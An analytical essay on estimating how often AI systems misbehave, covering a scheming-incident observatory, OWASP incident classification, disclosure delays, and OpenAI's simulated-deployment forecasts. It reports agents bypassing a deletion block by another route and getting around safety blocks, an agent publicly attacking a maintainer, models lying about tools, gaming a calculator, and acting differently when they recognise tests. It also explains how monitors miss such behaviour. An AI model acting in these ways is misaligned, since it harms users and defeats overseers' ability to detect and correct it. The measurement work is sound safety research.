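OpenAI can read its own agents' sessions, but outsiders learn only of the cases that somebody makes public. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, collects such cases from the social network X. The UK government's AI Security Institute funds the project. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. By late August it had recorded more than 1,600 for the year.

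Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe the Observatory's prototype. They looked for posts with evidence that an AI system had pursued a goal its user didn't want, hidden what it was doing, or both. For the five months from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, they counted incidents in four stages:

1. A keyword search found 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or surprise, and contained an image or a link to a shared chat.
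2. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, which left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the strength of the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

In one incident, a rule stopped an agent from deleting files, so the agent found another way to delete them. In the highest-scoring incident, an agent published a blog post attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse.

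The total depends heavily on the threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182.

The researchers chose the scoring model by comparing nine models with two human reviewers on 52 posts. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and the reviewers' consensus, and 0.70 between the two reviewers. The model seems to judge posts about as people do, but 52 posts are far too few to measure a small false-alarm rate. If the model gave 5 points or more to just one irrelevant post in 400, it would raise about 460 false alarms, about half of the 895 posts it counted. Reading a random 200 of those 895 would estimate the share that are real, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

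The first filter could also have lost many real cases, because it discarded 3.2 million posts. If one in 10,000 of those showed a real incident, the filter missed about 320.

### How the count could double

An incident only enters the Observatory's count if a user notices it and posts about it, and the researchers' software then recognises it. The expected count is therefore a product, plus false alarms:

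C = U r v w k + b

Here U is the number of sessions, r is the share in which the AI system misbehaves, v is the chance that the user notices, w is the chance that the user then posts the evidence on X, and k is the chance that the software classifies the post correctly. The term b represents false alarms, which are the background in the forward model.

Suppose people run 10 million sessions a month and an AI system misbehaves in one in every 1,000, which gives 10,000 cases. If users notice 30% of these cases and post 10% of the ones they notice, 300 cases appear on X. If the software recognises half of those and raises no false alarms, the count is 150, roughly the Observatory's figure for June. Doubling the misbehaviour rate would raise the count to 300, roughly its figure for July, but so would doubling the number of sessions, the share of cases users notice, the share of noticed cases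 they post, or the share of posted cases the software recognises.

| What changes | How it could raise the count | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage (U) | A popular new agent brings in many more sessions | Session counts from AI companies |
| Noticing (v) | Agents start listing their mistakes at the end of a task | Audits of random sessions, compared with what the users noticed |
| Posting (w) | News stories make users keener to share their own cases | Regular surveys of the same users |
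| Classification (k) | The researchers add search terms or change the scoring model | Old posts scored with both versions |
| False alarms (b) | Fake screenshots become popular | Human checks of a random sample of counted posts |

The changes don't have to be large. If usage and the rates of noticing, posting and classification each rose by 19%, the number of reported incidents would double with no change in the misbehaviour rate.

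The average misbehaviour rate can also rise without any product getting worse. Suppose AI systems misbehave in one in 1,000 agent sessions and one in 100,000 ordinary chats. If agent sessions grow from 5% to 10% of total use, the average rate rises by about 83%. Usage figures therefore need to be separate for each product. Separate figures would also help distinguish a change in how often people post about incidents from a change in misbehaviour, because news coverage would probably raise the counts for most products, while a fault in one agent would mainly raise the count for that agent.

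The researchers tried to allow for changes in posting. Their monthly count rose from 65 to 319 over the period, a factor of 4.9. The number of posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7, so the share of those posts with good evidence roughly tripled. The rise therefore probably did not come only from people talking more about misbehaving AI.

It doesn't rule out a rise in usage, though. Several widely used agents came out during those five months, including the OpenClaw agent framework. An agent that deletes a folder also tends to leave clearer evidence than a chatbot that gives a strange answer, so a shift from chatbots to agents could raise the share of posts with good evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between more misbehaviour, more use of agents and changes in reporting.

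The doubling in July is too large to be due to chance if incidents are independent, but June may have been an unusually quiet month. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) calls July a record, yet the prototype had already found 319 incidents in the 32 days up to 12 March. The total of 1,600 also implies an average of about 200 a month, compared with roughly 150 in June. News of the attack on Hugging Face in July may also have encouraged people to post.

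The merging step could hide part of a real increase in incidents. It can combine posts about the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days if their wording is similar enough. As incidents become more common, it is more likely to merge two separate cases.

Other lists count different things. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), a single entry in a monitor based on news stories, covers the Observatory's whole July total. The AI Incident Database, which covers many kinds of AI harm, added 148 incidents from May to July (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that this database contained only a small fraction of their incidents. Capture-recapture could estimate the total from that small overlap, but the estimate would probably be too high, because news editors and software developers notice different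 kinds of incident.

The Observatory wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents. Disclosures would be more useful if they included the number of sessions, because even a complete list of cases can't give a rate without a denominator. OpenAI warns that the misalignment reports it publishes don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

### Misfiled incidents in the OWASP analysis

Some analysts correct incident counts for classification errors. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten most important risks for applications built on language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared an expert ranking of 20 candidate risks with a ranking based on incidents. Lambros and Wilson lead the OWASP project, but their analysis is not an official OWASP publication.

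They labelled 6,639 incidents, of which 6,297 came from public databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from a database of AI harms. Three language models voted on the category of each incident. A human reviewer then labelled 1,200 incidents, and the researchers used these labels and 323 further checks to estimate two rates for each category. Precision is the share of incidents filed under a category that belong there. Recall is another name for the classifier's sensitivity. On average,

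true count = filed count × precision / sensitivity

The researchers' Bayesian model assigns separate probability distributions to precision and sensitivity, so the estimated incident rates reflect uncertainty about both. It also allows counts to vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution.

Precision was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. It was below 50% for four categories:

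| Category | Precision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (attacks on the numerical representations used to search documents) | 13% | Confusion with poisoned data |
| Hidden context exposure (leaks of an application's private instructions) | 31% | Many attacks also involve prompt injection |
| Compositional fine-tuning alignment subversion (further training that undoes a model's safeguards) | 33% | Only one incident checked, so the 90% interval runs from 3% to 78% |
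| Cross-modal safety bypass (attacks through images, video or audio) | 44% | Overlap with misinformation |

Correcting for precision removes incidents that don't belong in a category, but it can't add the ones the classifier missed. If the classifier files 100 incidents under vector and embedding weaknesses, about 13 of them belong there. The true number is about 26 if the classifier finds half of all such incidents and about 130 if it finds a tenth. Precision is 13% in both cases, because an analyst calculates it only from the incidents the classifier put in the category.

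Lambros and Wilson say that categories with low precision get large upward corrections. This doesn't follow from their definition, since low precision by itself can only lower a count. An upward correction has to come from low sensitivity.

Precision also changes with the mix of incidents, because of the base-rate effect. If real vector and embedding attacks became ten times as common and nothing else changed, precision for that category would rise from 13% to about 60%. An analyst who kept using 13% would estimate 28 correctly filed incidents instead of 130.

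The incident ranking is very uncertain, with most of its 90% intervals spanning ten or more of the 20 positions. Experts ranked prompt injection first and misinformation 13th. In the incident ranking, prompt injection was 12th, with an interval from 4th to 18th, and misinformation was 2nd. Agreement between the two rankings was only 0.20, with an interval of −0.16 to 0.57, so it may be no better than chance.

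The incidents had little effect on the combined ranking because the experts' votes carried three quarters of the weight. Prompt injection stayed in the top two, and only excessive agency (giving an application more power than it needs) clearly changed position, moving up into the middle group. For three categories, including vector and embedding weaknesses, the researchers used the experts' votes alone.

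Misinformation ranks high because of the AI-harm incidents, but nobody measured the classifier's precision on those incidents, or its sensitivity on them for 16 of the 20 categories. For the unmeasured sensitivities, the model used a prior with a mean of about 1% and a 90% range of about 0.05% to 2.9%. Dividing a count by a sensitivity in that range multiplies it by between 34 and about 2,000.

The human labels are uncertain too. The single reviewer overruled the models' consensus on 553 of the 1,200 incidents, and no second reviewer checked those decisions.

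Even perfect classification wouldn't recover the incidents that never reached a database. If 5% of 1,000 prompt injections and 50% of 200 data leaks become public, the databases will contain 50 prompt injections and 100 data leaks, so leaks will rank first even though they are a fifth as common.

### Influenza deaths in Philadelphia

Recent incidents may also be missing from a public list because nobody has disclosed them yet. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they estimate when people caught a disease. In 1918 nobody recorded daily influenza infections in Philadelphia, but there were records of daily deaths. Goldstein, Dushoff and colleagues (2009), in *Reconstructing influenza incidence by deconvolution of daily mortality time series*, used the deaths to estimate when the infections had happened.

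In terms of unfolding, the day of infection is the true category and the day of death is the detector's output. The response matrix gives the probability of each delay between infection and death among people who die of influenza. Because deaths follow infections by varying delays, the death curve is later and more spread out than the infection curve. The researchers estimated the infection curve from the death curve with the Richardson-Lucy iteration, the same algorithm as IBU.

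The algorithm needs a correction for deaths outside the observed period. For an infection on day j and death records from day K to day N, the probability that the death falls within the records is

q_j = Σ m_l, summed over delays l from K − j to N − j

where m_l is the probability of a delay of l days and negative delays have probability zero. This version of the formula comes from *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2*, which extends an earlier adaptation of the Richardson-Lucy algorithm. The probability q_j takes the place of the detection efficiency in the IBU formula.

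The estimates count only infections that end in death. If only a fifth of the deaths from one day's infections appear in the records, the algorithm multiplies the recorded number by five. This also multiplies the noise by five, so estimates for the last few days are the least reliable.

Goldstein and colleagues started from the death curve shifted back nine days. They stopped at the first iteration where chi-squared, a measure of the gap between predicted and recorded deaths, fell below 1, roughly the level expected from chance. This took six iterations for Philadelphia and four for New York State. The stopping rule is a form of refolding check, which can pass too early when the prior is poor. Here the prior was probably quite good, because it already had roughly the right shape and timing.

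Estimated infections in Philadelphia peaked around 1 or 2 October, before the city closed its schools, churches and theatres. Between 26 September and 3 October, the average number of people each infectious person infected fell by more than half. The researchers estimated that at most 16% of the people still at risk caught influenza that week, too few to explain the fall. They concluded that people had probably changed their behaviour before the official measures began.

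The exact dates are less certain. The estimated decline starts on 27 September, the day before a parade that drew 200,000 people. But in the researchers' simulations, the reconstructed growth phase ended about two days too early. Correcting for that would put the start of the decline just after the parade.

We also can't tell from the deaths alone how many people caught influenza. If 2% of infected people die, 100 deaths imply 5,000 infections, but if 1% die, they imply 10,000. *Time variations in the transmissibility of pandemic influenza in Prussia, Germany* makes the same point with a model in which a constant fatality rate cancels out. That rate affects the height of the infection curve but not its shape. The estimate of 16% also depends on the fatality rate, and assumes that at least 2% of infected people died.

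### Delays in disclosing agent incidents

Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger contains 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days.

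The ledger needs a simpler correction than the influenza records, because an analyst who knows when each incident began doesn't have to infer it from the disclosure date and only has to correct for incidents that are not yet public. If companies eventually disclose every incident, half of those that began 70 days ago should be public by now, so the analyst should double the number of public incidents that began on that date.

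For other ages, the correction depends on the full distribution of delays. This table assumes that undisclosed incidents have the same chance of becoming public each day, which gives an exponential distribution with a median of 70 days:

| Age of incident | Share already public | Multiply the count by |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7% | 15 |
| 30 days | 26% | 3.9 |
| 70 days | 50% | 2.0 |
| 140 days | 75% | 1.3 |
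| 365 days | 97% | 1.03 |

Without this correction, a steady rate of incidents would look like a sharp fall in recent months. But the correction also makes the latest estimates very noisy, because one public incident that began a week ago would be counted as 15, while zero would stay zero. Goldstein and colleagues advise having counts in the hundreds before using their method, but the ledger averages about four incidents a month.

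The factor of two is itself uncertain because it is estimated from 59 delays. The 95% interval for the share of disclosures made within 70 days is about 37% to 63%, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 to 2.7.

The median of 70 days is probably also too short, because of censoring. If an agent caused harm in August 2026 and the company discloses it in 2027, that long delay isn't in the ledger yet, so short delays are over-represented. If incidents happened at a steady rate over the ledger's 15 months and the delays were exponentially distributed, an observed median of 70 days would correspond to a true median of about 106 days. Only 37% of incidents would then be public after 70 days, and the correct factor would be 2.7.

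The bias is larger if incidents are becoming more common, because more of them are recent and have had little time to become public. If the number of incidents doubled every 140 days, the same calculation would give a true median of about 200 days and a factor of about 4.7. An analyst with the individual dates could correct for this by comparing each delay with the longest delay the ledger could have recorded for that incident.

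### Incidents that nobody discloses

All these factors assume that every incident eventually becomes public. Let N be the number of incidents that began on a given day, π the share that companies will ever disclose, and F(t) the share of those disclosures that happen within t days. The expected number in the ledger after t days is

N π F(t)

An analyst can estimate F(t) from the ledger's delays, but not π, the share of incidents that ever become public. A hundred incidents that all become public produce the same ledger, on average, as 1,000 incidents of which a tenth become public. If companies disclose half of all incidents, the count of incidents 70 days old must be multiplied by 4 instead of 2, and if they disclose a tenth, by 20. As with the unknown fatality rate in Philadelphia, an analyst can recover the trend but not the total if the share stays constant.

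π is probably below 100%, because a company may never notice an incident or may settle it privately with a customer. The disclosures that companies did make were also often incomplete. According to IT Brew, only 24% fully explained the root cause, and only 12% gave the exact model and version.

The share probably isn't constant either. Press attention or a new law could make companies disclose more incidents, which would look like a rise in misbehaviour. A law could also shorten the delays, so an analyst who kept using the old 70-day median would overcorrect recent counts.

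The ledger also comes from a vendor, Manifold, which has a commercial interest in showing that agents are risky and that companies disclose too little. Manifold's choice of which incidents to include affects both the count and the median delay, even if all 59 incidents are real.

To estimate π, an investigator needs a list of incidents that doesn't depend on disclosure. *Estimating age-specific COVID-19 fatality risk and time to death* similarly used separate Australian records of cases and deaths to estimate both the risk of dying and the time to death. For AI incidents, a company's internal records could replace the case records.

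Suppose auditors followed 100 incidents from those records until further disclosures were unlikely, and found that 20 had become public. The estimate of π would be 20%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the true median delay were 70 days, the count of public incidents of that age would need to be multiplied by 10. The result would still leave out every incident the company had missed.

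## OpenAI's simulated deployments

Estimating the true number of AI incidents takes records that outsiders rarely have, but some decisions don't require that number. A company replacing one chatbot model with another mainly wants to know whether the new model will misbehave more often, and it can run the same detector on both. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on OpenAI's models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They predicted the apparent rate of each kind of misbehaviour (the share of answers their detector would flag) and compared their predictions with the apparent rates after release.

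### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a grader, another language model with fixed instructions, check each answer for each known kind. The share it flags is the forecast.
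5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations.

The graders, copies of GPT-5 Thinking, checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as lying about tools. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying details. They left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

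A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and replayed conversations are also harder to recognise as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For the traditional tests in the study, the figure was at least 98.9%.

### Results for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4

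The researchers made forecasts for three models. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts retrospectively, but fixed the main GPT-5.4 forecast before looking at the outcomes.

OpenAI first tested whether the simulation could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. It compared the simulation with its "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Both methods covered nine kinds of harmful content, and 13 of the 27 apparent rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of these 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 27, the simulation was right in 20 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

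Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model scored 100%, so the prompts gave no direction. Without those three cases, the simulation would still do better, scoring 9 out of 10 against 7 for the difficult prompts, but ten cases is a very small sample.

The researchers also predicted the value of each rate. Across 60 pairs of a category and a model, the correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the measured rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

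The high correlation partly reflects the fact that some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. Both have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

### The previous rate as a forecast

Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the previous rates. The data didn't support it. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, in flags per 100,000 answers:

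| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The score measures how improbable the observed counts would be if the forecast were correct. If p is the forecast and q the measured rate, the penalty for a wrong forecast is approximately

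q ln(q/p) − (q − p)

This penalises errors on common behaviours much more than errors on rare ones. The forecast for fabricating facts was 2.5 times too low, and it was penalised about 40 times as much as the forecast for extremism, which was 3.5 times too low. The simulation would have had the better average if fabricating facts had been left out, but would have been much further behind if lying about tools had been. Because the result depends so much on one or two categories, the test can't show which forecast is better in general.

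In 8 of the 11 categories where the apparent rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer to the new rate than the previous rate was. OpenAI reasonably regards these categories as the most important, but the comparison favours the simulation because it includes only categories where the previous rate was a bad forecast, and nobody knows in advance which ones those will be.

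The simulation did better against the difficult prompts. To turn scores on those prompts into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. The simulation beat the resulting estimates in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). A line through three points is a fairly weak competitor, however, and this result comes from a third version of the analysis:

| Version | Simulation against previous rates | Simulation against difficult prompts |
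|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Revised after release, before seeing outcomes | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The researchers revised the forecasts because they had made the simulation more realistic. They later corrected two errors that had favoured the simulation, including GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which had been mistyped as 74 instead of 267.7. They say the final result against the difficult prompts shouldn't count as confirmation. The forecasts made before release didn't clearly beat either alternative.

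### Why the calculator forecast failed

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would become about six times rarer, but it became three times more common, so the actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If the replay had worked like the real product, the apparent rates in the two would have matched apart from chance. For the categories with the largest errors, most of the error appeared in this comparison. The choice of conversations mattered less, since replacing GPT-5.2's with GPT-5.4's changed the simulated rates by a factor of at most about 2.5.

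Williams and colleagues mainly blame software that generated the replayed answers differently from the real product, and say they have since fixed it. Tools are a more lasting problem, because an agent's next step may depend on a website or file that has changed. For coding agents, they had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had only limited information, a judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. When it had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

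### Comparing apparent rates without unfolding

The comparison between forecast and outcome needs no unfolding if the grader makes errors at the same rates in both samples. Let s be its sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate, and let r₁ and r₂ be the true rates in the simulation and after release. The apparent rates are

p₁ = f + (s − f) r₁ and p₂ = f + (s − f) r₂

Subtracting one from the other gives

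p₂ − p₁ = (s − f)(r₂ − r₁)

If s is greater than f, the sample with the higher apparent rate also has the higher true rate, and equal apparent rates mean equal true rates, even if the investigator doesn't know s or f. A grader with s equal to f would be useless because every forecast would look perfect. With Lumivate's silent gate, for example, a predicted failure rate of zero would have appeared correct for any new agent.

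The ratio of apparent rates can still be misleading, because false alarms make errors in the forecasts look smaller. Suppose false alarms add 10 flags per 100,000 answers to both samples, and the grader also flags 2 real cases per 100,000 in the simulation and 10 after release. The apparent rates are 12 and 20, so the forecast seems to be off by a factor of 1.7, but the real cases differ by a factor of 5. Missed cases don't have this effect if the grader misses the same share in both samples.

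Physicists do something similar when they fold a theory's prediction and compare it with the raw data. *Unfolding by Folding* (Vischia, 2020) turns this into a way of estimating the true distribution. The algorithm randomly varies a trial distribution, folds each version through the response matrix, keeps the one whose prediction is closest to the data, and repeats the process from there. It never inverts the matrix, but it can't distinguish between distributions that fold to the same prediction. Vischia reports good results even with 20 true bins and only 10 outputs, but many distributions give the same prediction in that case, so the answer must depend partly on the starting point.

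OpenAI's researchers run the real grader on the simulated answers, so they don't need a response matrix. But they don't know how many of those answers are bad, whereas physicists who fold a theory know the true distribution behind their prediction because they chose it. A match with the data therefore supports the physicists' theory about the true distribution, but for OpenAI it shows only that the simulation resembles the real deployment, as measured by the grader.

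Apparent rates from different detectors aren't comparable either. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the monitor rated about 0.01% of simulated coding sessions as severity 3 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. In results published about four months later, it rated 0.135% of GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks as severity 3 or higher. The later rate is more than ten times the earlier one, but OpenAI had also raised the number of tracked categories from 6 to 11 and used a different set of tasks.

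Outside researchers have this problem whenever they can't see a model's chain of thought. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. For the deception categories, the average error was a factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the chain of thought and 3.1 when it couldn't, though that difference could be due to chance.

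### When the detector misses more of the new model's failures

Comparing an old model with a new one requires the grader to have the same error rates on both, and these can change between models. In this invented example, each sample has 100,000 answers and the grader raises no false alarms:

| Sample | Bad answers | Sensitivity | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, real conversations | 100 | 80% | 80 |
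| New model, simulation | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| New model, real conversations | 200 | 40% | 80 |

The new model gives twice as many bad answers, but the apparent rate is the same. Checking the forecast after release doesn't reveal the problem, because the grader misses the same share of the new model's failures in both samples. The forecasts of 80 flags and an unchanged apparent rate are both exactly right.

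The rate of false alarms can also differ between models. In the simulation, GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspects that its software for removing personal details causes false alarms in this category, perhaps at different rates for the two models.

A comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol shows why this matters. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models. The monitor gave a severity of 3 or more to 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a difference much too large to be chance. But it judged the runs by their chain of thought, and Astra's chain of thought is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. If false alarms are negligible, the ratio of the true rates is

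r_Astra / r_Sol = (34 / 73) × (s_Sol / s_Astra)

The two models would misbehave equally often if the monitor's sensitivity for Astra were 47% of its sensitivity for Sol, for example 37% for Astra and 80% for Sol. A drop that large is possible for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. On 21 real sessions that people had labelled as severity 3, the GPT-5.5 monitor gave the right severity 97.6% of the time. When OpenAI removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, it gave the right grade to fewer than half of severity 3 cases.

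Still, part of Astra's improvement is probably real, because it also did better in tests that could be scored directly from its actions. In one test, where a second program had blocked an action as unsafe, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In another, Sol attacked a planted system outside its task in 55% of runs and Astra in none. Astra may have behaved better partly because it recognised tests, since its reasoning in the replayed tasks mentioned being evaluated 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding the tasks where either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags than Sol.

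An investigator could check for such a drop in sensitivity with fairly few staged cases. If the monitor caught 40 of 50 staged cases for each model, its sensitivity for Astra would very probably be at least 80% of its sensitivity for Sol, well above the 47% at which the models' true misbehaviour rates would be equal. This check takes far less labelling than estimating a small false-alarm rate, but the staged cases have to be as hard to detect as each model's real ones.

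### Decisions that need a true rate

OpenAI's first use of the method before a release needed only a comparison. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company mainly wanted to know whether the new model was much worse than the old one, in which case it would investigate further. Other decisions need more:

| Decision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Release the new model or keep the old one | Apparent rates from one detector, and evidence that its error rates are similar for both models |
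| Hire enough people to review the flags | The expected apparent rate |
| Show that failures are below a fixed limit | The true rate, or an upper bound on it |
| Estimate how many users a fault will harm | The true rate |
| Choose between two companies' models | One detector run on both models, or a true rate for each |

Suppose a company has promised that fewer than 50 in 100,000 answers will contain fabricated facts. Its grader flags 40 in 100,000 for both the old model and the new one. If the grader has a sensitivity of 50% and raises no false alarms, the true rate for both is 80 in 100,000. The comparison correctly shows that the new model is no worse than the old one, but the company needs to know the grader's sensitivity to discover that both models exceed the promised limit.

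OpenAI says simulated deployments can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, so developers still need tests designed to provoke it.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. Williams and colleagues found none in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, and calculated that any new kind probably occurred in fewer than about 3 in 100,000, or about 20 of those conversations. They assumed that their search would always find a kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least 10 times. The main evidence for this is that the search found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, but they already knew about that behaviour.
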